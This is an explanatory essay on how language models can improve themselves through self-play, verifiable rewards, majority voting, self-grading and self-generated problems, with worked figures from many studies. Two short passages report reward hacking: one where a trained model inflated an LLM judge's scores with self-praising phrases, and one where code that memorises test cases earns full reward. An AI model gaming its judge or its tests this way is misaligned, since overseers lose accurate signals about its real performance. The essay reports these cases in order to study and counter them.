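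A self-training system can need very little outside information. Branwen imagines a Go program that hasn't been told the komi, the points White receives for moving second. It could practise under both 6.5 and 7.5, then ask its human opponent which applies. The answer is a single bit, and the rest of its play comes from computation. He also describes a MuZero-style learner that plays only random opponents. It could learn the rules from those games, practise against itself and become superhuman, whereas a simpler learner with the same opponents would stop improving once it always won.

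Language models can get a similar benefit from search. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports significant gains in chess, Connect Four and Hex when a model guides a search and evaluates the positions without calling a separate game engine. In a second method, the model learns to write out the tree of possibilities as text before it moves. With either method, the improvement lasts only for the game being played unless training feeds the search results back into the weights, as AlphaZero's training did.

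### Programs and proof checkers as judges

Developers get closest to AlphaZero's arrangement with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program supplies the score. The program may run code on test inputs or check a formal proof, accepting it only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

Proof checkers and code tests get their information from different places. A proof checker checks proofs against fixed rules, so it can keep evaluating proofs of new problems indefinitely, just as the rules of Go can settle any number of new games. It can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Code tests are based on what somebody thought the program should do, and they cover only some inputs. If a sorting function is tested on only three lists, code that recognises those lists and prints stored answers earns full reward without being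 able to sort anything.

Branwen suggests that a coding model could also learn to imitate the interpreter that runs code, then generate any number of problems to train on. Like MuZero, it would rely on a learned imitation for feedback, which would need occasional correction against the real interpreter.

For questions about the world, no program can derive the answer from rules. The comment under *Planning in LLMs* proposes letting a model build a large tree of arguments and work out which unknown premise would change its conclusions most. The model would send only that premise to a person or an experiment, then train on the tree with the answer filled in. For example, the premise might be that a drug raises the survival of certain cancer patients by ten percentage points. The model can work out that this premise matters most, but it needs data from patients, such as the results of a trial,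 to learn whether it is true.

### Learning from its own best answers

In self-distillation, a model trains on output that it used extra computation to produce. The model can use that computation to make several attempts, of which only the best are kept for training, or to produce a long chain of reasoning.

Another version takes a majority vote. The model answers each question about 20 times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and makes the model more likely to give it. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time. A vote over 21 attempts picks the right answer 83 percent of the time, so training on the vote helps. If the model gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the vote picks it 17 percent of the time, and training on the vote makes the model worse at that question. The method therefore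 works on a set of questions if the model favors the right answer on most of them.

Branwen also discusses a case from OpenAI's work on GPT-3, in which researchers fine-tuned a small version of the model on French translations produced by a large version. The small version then translated much better. He argues that translations of simple sentences contain too little French to explain the gain. In his account, the small model already had the ability but did not reliably identify the task from the prompt, and the examples corrected this. The translations could still have taught it some French, though, because they came from a different and more capable model.

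He compares the effect to a surprise shark attack, "a trick that only works once". Once the model reliably uses its best existing method, repeating the process may fix a few errors but can't keep improving it indefinitely. According to the comment under *Planning in LLMs*, such training stopped helping in practice after two or three rounds. The comment predates reasoning models, so the number of rounds may be out of date, and it concerns training without an outside check.

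Another commenter there, faul_sname, accepts that the gain has a limit but sees no reason it must be low. Their example starts from a valid chain of reasoning. The model describes a mistake someone might make in it, writes a version with that mistake, and then practises finding the error and recovering from it. The program can compare the recovery with the valid original. This can teach a model to notice its own mistakes, provided the original was valid.

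Some schemes offer neither new facts nor useful extra computation. One example is a student network that starts from random weights and trains only to get high scores for its text from an existing language model. According to the same comment, the student would find some gibberish that scores well and learn very little of the existing model's knowledge.

### The sharpening account

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of drawing out hidden knowledge into a mathematical theory. It starts from the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them using its own judgement. If the model is better at scoring answers than writing them, training can push it towards the answers it scores highly, a process the paper calls sharpening.

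For their mathematical analysis, Huang and colleagues use the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. That probability is easy to compute for a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time. After A it chooses evenly among ten endings, while after B it always writes the same ending. Picking the likeliest token at each step gives an answer with a probability of 0.06, but the answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that picking the likeliest token at each step is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only if that answer's probability is above one half.

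Let *y*\*(*x*) be the most probable answer to question *x* under the original model. A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[ new model's probability of *y*\*(*x*) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

over questions drawn at random. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the new model gives the original's favourite answer with a probability of at least 90 percent on at least 95 percent of questions. The definition doesn't mention correctness. If the favourite answer is wrong, a perfectly sharpened model will be wrong nearly every time.

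Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of getting there. In the first, the model writes *N* answers to each question and then fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. The second uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

π(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*y*, *x*)/β)

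where *r* is the score. When the score is ln π, this comes to π raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Take three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At β = 1 they become 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18, and at β = 0.1 they become 0.81, 0.19 and less than 0.01.

The account depends on three assumptions, the first being that answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and when Phi-3.5-Mini answered competition mathematics problems, its correct answers were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. They then trained some of the models on their own selected answers, and the gain carried over into the weights.

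The second assumption, coverage, is that the original model produces its best answer often enough for sampling to find it. They measure this by the average over questions of 1/π(*y*\*(*x*)|*x*), where π(*y*\*(*x*)|*x*) is the probability that the model gives its best answer to question *x*. If that probability is one in 20 on every question, the average is 20. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes use fewer.

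The third assumption is that the network can represent the improved behaviour. A model can write 50 separate answers in parallel and keep the best one, and training can often teach it to produce that answer directly. But a long chain of reasoning is serial, since each step depends on the one before. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a network can't always compress such a chain into an immediate answer. For example, a model that has learned to multiply long numbers step by step may still need to write out the steps.

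### Does the training add ability?

Once developers began training reasoning models with verifiable rewards, researchers disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes answers it could already produce more likely. The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* had already taken the second view of earlier methods, self-distillation and training on human preferences, writing that they "increase the prior of pre-existing outputs, nothing less, nothing more".

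The usual test is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that trained models did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had many. Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. After training, it solves 70 percent of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt rises from 5 to 63 percent, but its score with 256 attempts falls from almost 100 to 70 percent, because training has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

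DeepMind had seen something similar in the original AlphaGo. Its network became a stronger player through self-play, but the search worked better with the earlier network that imitated human players. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, objected that allowing many attempts gives credit for lucky answers. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for these models, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, which is a fairer test but needs a reliable way to mark reasoning.

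Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. They reported in 2025 that the trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. This is the best evidence against the strong claim that such training only reshuffles answers the model could already give, though it comes from one small model. The original may also have had a chance of success too small to show up in those attempts.

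The formula for ideal training suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound. Suppose an outside checker gives a right answer a score of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. After ideal training, a right answer that the original model would write once in 10,000 attempts would have a probability of 69 percent. In the formula, training has only made an existing answer more likely, but a user would say the model has learned to solve the problem. The model has to find that answer first, though, and with eight attempts at the problem it has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting any reward.

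Practicing on easier problems can get a model round this. If a problem takes four steps and the model gets each right 10 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise its success rate on each step to 60 percent. It would then solve the whole problem 13 percent of the time, often enough to train on it directly. So what the original model could do in 256 attempts doesn't determine what it can reach after many rounds of training, as long as something reliable checks each round. Without an outside checker, the model's errors can also accumulate from round to round.

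### Tracing the source in a given system

Yang and colleagues sort training data by whether a system finds it in existing collections, gets it by acting in an environment, or writes it itself. The split into problem, answer and judgement is more useful for tracing where a particular method gets its information.

| Method | Problem | Answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | learner's own games | learner, with search | outside: exact rules |
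| MuZero | learner's own games | learner, searching a learned model | outside: results of real games |
| Verifiable rewards for code | usually outside | learner | outside: running the code on tests |
| Majority voting | usually outside | learner | learner's most common answer |
| Writing stories and training on all of them | learner | learner | none |

1. Mark which problems, answers and judgements came from outside the learner during this training, note separately any that an earlier model supplied, and ask what each outside source can get wrong.
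2. For the other entries, check whether the model spent more computation producing the training data than it will spend in use. If it did, training may save users that work.
3. If nothing came from outside and the model spent no extra computation, expect it to become more uniform rather than more capable.

Some training signals combine a model's output with information from outside. About Whisper-V3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, a comment under *Planning in LLMs* says that 80 percent of the training data came from the model's predecessor. The predecessor was transcribing real recordings, so the sounds came from outside even though most of the transcripts didn't. Yang and colleagues describe another case, in which a language model rated web pages written by people for educational value, and a classifier learned from the ratings which pages to keep. Models trained on the selected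 pages scored 12 percent higher on MMLU than models trained on unfiltered text.

Suppose a company says that its model taught itself pharmacology by writing questions about drugs, answering each one 20 times and training on the majority answer. The questions, the answers and the choice of which answer to train on all came from the model, and the extra computation went into the repeated attempts. The model could well become more reliable at calculating doses, where it knows the method but sometimes makes mistakes. It could not learn of a drug interaction that doctors first noticed after its training data ended, unless that interaction followed from what it already knew.

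## Measuring whether a model can judge its own answers

The training program for the pharmacology model only counted how often each answer came up, so the model never marked an answer. Many self-training methods instead have the model mark its own answers, on the assumption that marking is easier than writing. The marks are useful only if they separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

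### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let *f* be the model that writes the answers and *g* the model that marks them. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score *J*(*f*) is the share of *f*'s answers that are right. The generation-verification gap is how much that average rises when *g*'s marks decide which answers count:

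gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*, filtered or reweighted by *g*'s marks) − *J*(*f*)

In self-training, *f* and *g* are the same model. Researchers need the correct answers to calculate the gap, but the model never sees them.

Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time. As a judge, it accepts 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 24 percentage points. If training were perfect, a student model would reproduce the accepted answers exactly and be right 64 percent of the time. In general,

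(right : wrong) after = (right : wrong) before × *a*/*b*

where *a* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *b* is the share of wrong ones. Here 2 : 3 becomes 16 : 9.

If the judge did equally well in the next round, the student's successor would be right 83 percent of the time. But the judge had already accepted every wrong answer the student learned, so it can't detect most of the remaining mistakes.

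| Round | Right before | Judge accepts, of right answers | Judge accepts, of wrong answers | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Second, same judge quality | 64% | 80% | 30% | 83% |
| Second, mostly hidden mistakes | 64% | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| Second, no discrimination | 64% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

In the last row the judge accepts both kinds of answer equally often, so it doesn't help. A much stricter judge that accepted 10 percent of each wouldn't help either. A judge that always gave a given answer the same mark could help only once, because in the second round it would accept every answer it had accepted in the first.

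### Where a gap appeared

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of open models, including Llama and Qwen, before any fine-tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and marked each answer once. On mathematics problems, the gap was zero or negative for the smallest models with nearly every marking method, even though these models solved some of the problems.

Among larger models, the gap did not grow steadily with size. A strong model has fewer mistakes left to remove, and they tend to be subtle. The researchers therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement and then averages over questions. If all the questions in the example were alike, the relative gap would be 24/60, or 0.4. With some methods of marking, such as reasoning about an answer and then scoring it out of 10, the relative gap rose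 steadily with the computation used in the model's first round of training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. When one model marked another's answers, the absolute gap was larger for stronger markers and smaller for stronger writers.

Trivia questions produced almost no gap. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41 percent of them correctly, and filtering changed that by less than half a percentage point, probably because a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

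On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from filtering, even though checking a solution just requires making sure that no number repeats in a row, column or box. Filtering raised the 72-billion-weight model's score from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, while the 7-billion version stayed at about 2 percent. A model may be unable to check an answer even when the check is easy in principle.

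The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on school mathematics, which agrees with the estimate in the comment under *Planning in LLMs*. The gap fell about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Two of the models improved by more than their gap in the first round, but only because training had also taught them to write answers in the format the test required. Any gain larger than the gap needs an explanation like this. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap sizes may be out of date.

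### Mistakes in writing and mistakes in judging

GPT-4o rhymed "out" with "soft" in a poem, then appeared to reject the rhyme when asked about it. This is evidence against its understanding, but the rejection is useful for training because a program could use it to discard the poem and make such rhymes less likely. If GPT-4o had made the same mistake when judging the poem, it would have approved it, and training would have reinforced the bad rhyme.

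A perfectly consistent model can't teach itself anything by grading its own answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. An inconsistent model can benefit, but only if its verdict is right more often than its answer when the two conflict.

How much a judge helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the errors in the answers. Suppose the model is right 40 percent of the time and its judge marks 20 percent of answers wrongly, regardless of the answer. The judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, so 73 percent of the accepted answers are right. If half of the wrong answers instead come from false beliefs that the judge shares, it accepts all of those, and therefore 60 percent of wrong answers overall. Only 47 percent of the accepted answers are then right. If all the wrong answers come from shared beliefs, only 35 percent of the accepted answers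 are right, which is below the model's original 40 percent, so training on them makes the model worse.

Independence alone doesn't make a good judge, since a coin toss is independent of everything but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The calculation shows that a test of a judge should use the model's own wrong answers, because a judge may spot other people's mistakes but miss its own. The test should also report *a* and *b* separately, because a judge that accepts everything has high overall accuracy whenever most of the answers are right.

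A single model can produce judgements that are partly independent of each other. Song and colleagues had models mark answers by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", by a reasoned yes or no, and by a reasoned score. The marks from different methods were often only weakly correlated. For the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model, no single method produced a gap above 2.5 points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three produced a gap of 3.65 points.

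### Correcting one's own reasoning

Self-correction uses the same ability without changing the weights. The model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. Accuracy then changes by

(share of answers turned from wrong to right) − (share turned from right to wrong)

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models reviewing their own answers usually changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. After two reviews, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89 percent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, and that the request for a review pushed the model towards one of them.

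Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. In some, the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7 percent under that rule. In another paper, the prompt asking the model to review its answer contained fuller instructions than the original question. When Huang, Chen and colleagues moved those instructions into the original question, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent and the revised one 75.1 percent. They also found that having several copies of a model debate an answer worked less well than taking a majority vote over the same number of responses.

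More recent models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a second pass without outside help. One task, SAT, is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them is hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check by substituting the values. The other tasks below are a set of difficult reasoning problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

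| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with other ways of using the same computation, so some of the gains may come simply from trying again. That alone can't explain the SAT result. If Mistral had started from scratch, it would have lost about two thirds of its right answers, but it lost only 6 percent of them, so it must have been checking its answers. Claude Haiku, by contrast, lost 38 percent of its right answers on the reasoning problems and corrected only 20 percent of its wrong ones.

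The gain tended to be larger for kinds of reasoning problem whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), though other language models rated how easy the answers were to check. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, so there is no single right answer to check. Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

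A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for it to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that the stronger model's errors are deeper. Stav and colleagues' results only partly support this. On the open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9 percent of its errors and Mistral about 15 percent. On SAT, Gemini corrected all of its few errors and Mistral about half. When a model can check its answer mechanically, deep errors are no harder to detect than shallow ones.

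### Recognising facts

Most facts have no such check, but recognising a fact may still be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three sources of the generation-verification gap. The gap is computational when checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as in SAT. It is aesthetic when a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. It is factual when a model can recognise a fact more easily than recall it, much as a person can pick a name from a list more easily than remember it unaided.

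One study fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and the gap between the two abilities usually shrank with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to recognise them.

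When the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. A model that accepts both can't use its own judgments to get rid of the old one.

Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 percent. This may differ from Song and colleagues' finding of no gap on trivia because Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, which may seem far more plausible to them. The models in the two studies are also two generations apart. Davidson and colleagues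 did not test self-training, so it is unknown how much of the 37-point gain would remain there.

Giving the models more time to reason did not close the gap. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which does little to improve *a*/*b*.

A judge from another company may not be fully independent either. On questions about stock prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. If each was wrong 8 percent of the time, each would also be wrong on more than 16 percent of the questions the other missed. Either model would still be a useful judge of the other, but a worse one than its overall accuracy suggests.

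### What the theory predicts over many rounds

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the whole course of self-training. They measure the model as a solver by its average uncertainty *U*ₛ, which is −ln of the probability that it gives to an answer it has written. *U*ᵥ is the same quantity for the best of several answers, chosen after the model has thrown out those it scored badly. Both fall during training, at rates that depend on the gap *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ:

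d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*, d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*, with *E* ≈ *kG* − *b*₀

where α, β, *k* and *b*₀ are constants to fit to the data. Because α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap shrinks exponentially and training runs out of anything to learn from.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and *b*₀ = 0. If *U*ₛ starts at 1.0 and *U*ᵥ at 0.7, both end at 0.4. If *U*ᵥ starts at 0.6 instead, both end at 0.2, so starting with a better judge leads to a better result. In the researchers' experiments, the measured curves followed this exponential shape. The researchers also found that when a limited amount of outside data is used in the judging, the stage at which it is added makes little difference.

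The equations fit the curves but don't explain them in terms of how a network works. More importantly, this measure tracks uncertainty rather than error, so a model can improve on it by becoming certain of a false answer.

The same limit appears in the theory of self-rewarding, in which a model's own scores serve as its reward for many rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability, as in the sharpening account. It also uses that account's measure of coverage, κ, which is large when even the model's most likely answers have low probabilities. If each of these answers has 50 tokens, and each token has a probability of 0.8, κ is about 70,000.

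They prove that in the worst case, a single round of training on *n* samples fails at a rate of at least roughly

√(κ ln|Π| / *n*)

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. Failure here means that the model still gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. Over repeated rounds, though, the influence of the starting value of κ shrinks exponentially. Each round makes the model more certain of its favourites, which makes the next round more reliable. The remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many samples halve it. The proof assumes that the favourite always keeps some minimum probability and a clear lead over the runner-up.

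This explains how a hesitant model can become decisive without outside help, but not how it could correct its mistakes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, and each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them. The wrong answer's probability rises to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. The process is stable, and the model becomes highly consistent. If the model's most probable answer is right on 70 percent of questions, accuracy can approach 70 percent but not pass it, unless learning on some questions changes which answers are most probable on others.

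Fu and colleagues accurately describe the result of repeated self-rewarding as internal stability and consistency. A real system could do better than the simplified one, because a model that writes a critique before scoring an answer may draw on knowledge that the answer's probability doesn't reflect. Testing this requires comparing the model's scores with correct answers.

### Generous judges and self-praise

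When the models in Song and colleagues' experiments scored their own answers out of 10, the most common score for every model was 10. The researchers call this self-bias. Because the models scored only their own answers, the result shows that they scored generously, not that they preferred their own work to anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's output to their own. Generous scoring does no harm if right answers still score higher than wrong ones, but when wrong answers also get full marks, no threshold can separate the two.

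Training can create this problem even if the judge starts out fair. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to simulate software, for instance by predicting what a computer terminal would display after a given command. Another language model, the judge, rated the predictions for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model being trained learned to raise its scores without improving its simulations, by inserting phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

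In terms of the worked example, training had raised *b*. The model tried many phrasings, some happened to get high marks from the judge, and training made those more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive the judge. A judge that marks ordinary answers accurately can therefore become unreliable during training, because training steers the model toward answers that the judge marks too highly.

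The Qwen Team used three countermeasures. First, an external program checked some of the predictions and contributed a tenth of the combined reward, and praise could not influence that part. Second, the judge had to look for an exact match where the correct output was fully predictable. Third, the training code removed the model's reasoning before the judge read the prediction, so any praise in the reasoning had no effect.

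The team also tried asking the judge only whether a prediction could have come from a real computer. Training with this question barely improved the model, because the judge too often rejected good predictions, even some nearly identical to the real output.

### Good feedback that models don't use

A correct judgement is useful only if the learner can act on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, another model wrote an explanation of the error. This second model had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its explanation.

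The models improved quickly over the first few attempts, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. For the best models, the gap was 15 to 25 percent on competition mathematics and 3 to 8 percent on hard science questions. On problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, failure to use clear and accurate feedback was a bigger cause than bad feedback. It accounted for 63 to 100 percent of these failures, depending on the task. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed with people on 96 percent of a sample.

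Jiang and colleagues could not explain why models fail to correct some of their wrong answers. They found that a model's confidence in its first answer did not predict which problems it would fail to correct, nor did the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. These problems also differed from model to model. Models did better when they had to write 25 answers and any they had already tried were discarded, but they still failed to correct some problems.

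Feedback still helps a lot overall. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions of real responses with and without outside feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases on its own and in 89 percent with feedback, while a small model went from 26 to 53 percent. The large model could therefore find and fix most of the faults without being told about them. The two studies are compatible, because a model can benefit a lot from feedback without using all of it.

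In both experiments the feedback went into the context window, and the model had to use it to write a better answer. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this difficulty because it changes the weights whether or not the model would have used the feedback in conversation. But if a model keeps repeating its mistake even when given a good explanation, it produces no better answers for training to reinforce.

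## Training on self-made problems without an answer key

In most of the experiments so far, people supplied the problems, even when the model graded its own answers. Several research groups have built training loops in which the model also writes the problems, with no answer key. Their results test premise 1 of the four-step argument, which says that a system that teaches itself must choose useful problems as well as tell better answers from worse.

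### One round of the loop

Most of these systems repeat five steps:

1. A proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A solver answers each problem several times.
3. A rule fixes the answer to train towards, which may be the result of running a program or the solver's own most common answer.
4. The solver gets a reward for each attempt that matches this answer, and the proposer gets one for problems of useful difficulty.
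5. The training program updates the weights of both, and the next round begins.

The proposer and the solver can be two copies of a language model or a single model with two different prompts. A problem has useful difficulty if the solver gets it right only some of the time.

### Absolute Zero: running code for the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used problems about short Python programs. For example, a program might double every number in a list and reverse the order, turning 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. It may also have to write the program from a few examples and a short description. Python then tests the solver's program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

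One model plays both roles. It writes the program and the input, but Python computes the output, so the correct answer comes from an external checker. Python also screens the problems, and a program enters training only if it runs without an error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output on two runs. The researchers supplied one starting program, which returns its input unchanged.

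If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and 0 otherwise

The proposer's reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. Training therefore pushes the proposer towards the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve.

The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion weights, from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which had used 57,000 of them. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

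"Zero" describes only this stage of training, since the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. Some of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities they already had. After this training, the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B reached a combined average of 46.8, compared with 46.7 for its developer's instruction-tuned version, which learned from ordinary fine-tuning data.

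Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the choice of problems matters. They trained the general-purpose model only to solve problems, prompting it to propose them but not rewarding it for good ones. Its average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it also learned to propose. About four fifths of the gain therefore came without any training in choosing problems, though Python still threw out the broken programs and supplied the answers.

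### R-Zero: voting for the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python. Their proposer, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If a share *p* of the answers match it, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. After training the Challenger, the researchers had it write 8,000 questions and kept those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed. They then trained the Solver to give the most common answer and started the next round.

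To find out how often the labels were right, they compared 200 labels from each of the first three rounds with GPT-4o's answers. Each round is 15 training steps.

| Training steps | Maths average, 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | Labels right in the 4-billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | – |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 79% |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 69% |
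| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 63% |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | not reported |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving slightly until the third round, even as its labels got worse, and then lost 2.5 points. The label accuracies are estimates, because GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but the downward trend is large. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline in label accuracy is a fundamental problem for such systems.

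The 4-billion model also improved on general reasoning tests. The paper's abstract gives that gain as 7.54 points, but the scores in its results table rose by only 4.8, from 26.3 to 31.2.

Huang, Yu and colleagues trained the same four base models with Absolute Zero for comparison. R-Zero's average mathematics score was higher on all four, by 1 to 3.5 points. This shows that a training loop without any external checker can do well for a while. It doesn't show that voting is better than running code, because R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on programs, and the comparison used R-Zero's results at step 45, where its 4-billion-parameter model peaked.

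### Why a vote helps on one question and harms on another

Suppose the Solver is asked for the area of a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 4. If 55 percent of its answers are 12, the correct area, a vote over enough attempts will pick 12, and training will make that answer more likely.

Suppose instead that only 30 percent of the answers are 12, while 45 percent are 24 because the Solver did not halve the product, and the rest are scattered. 24 will usually win the vote. When training compares each attempt's reward with the average, answers of 24 score 0.55 above it, while the right answers and the scattered ones both score 0.45 below it. After a few rounds, nearly every attempt gives 24, and the disagreement that might have exposed the error is gone.

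If 30 percent of the attempts reached the right answer, it would still win the vote as long as the wrong answers were all different. The vote fails because many attempts share the same wrong answer, which tends to happen when the error comes from a misconception rather than a slip.

R-Zero's rules treat the two triangle cases the same way. The Challenger's reward is 0.9 in both, since 0.55 and 0.45 are equally far from one half, and both questions would normally pass the filter. As the Challenger learns to write harder questions, more of them are likely to be of the second kind, which is consistent with the fall in label accuracy from 79 to 63 percent.

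### Early gains and then one answer to everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the voting method, which they call Self-Rewarded Training, for much longer. They used existing mathematics problems with the answers removed, so the model supplied only the labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem and got a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the most common one.

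At its best, the method roughly doubled the original model's score on exams not used in training. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, the model reached about 75 percent of the score that training on correct answers eventually achieved, and its accuracy began to fall steeply after 400 to 600 steps.

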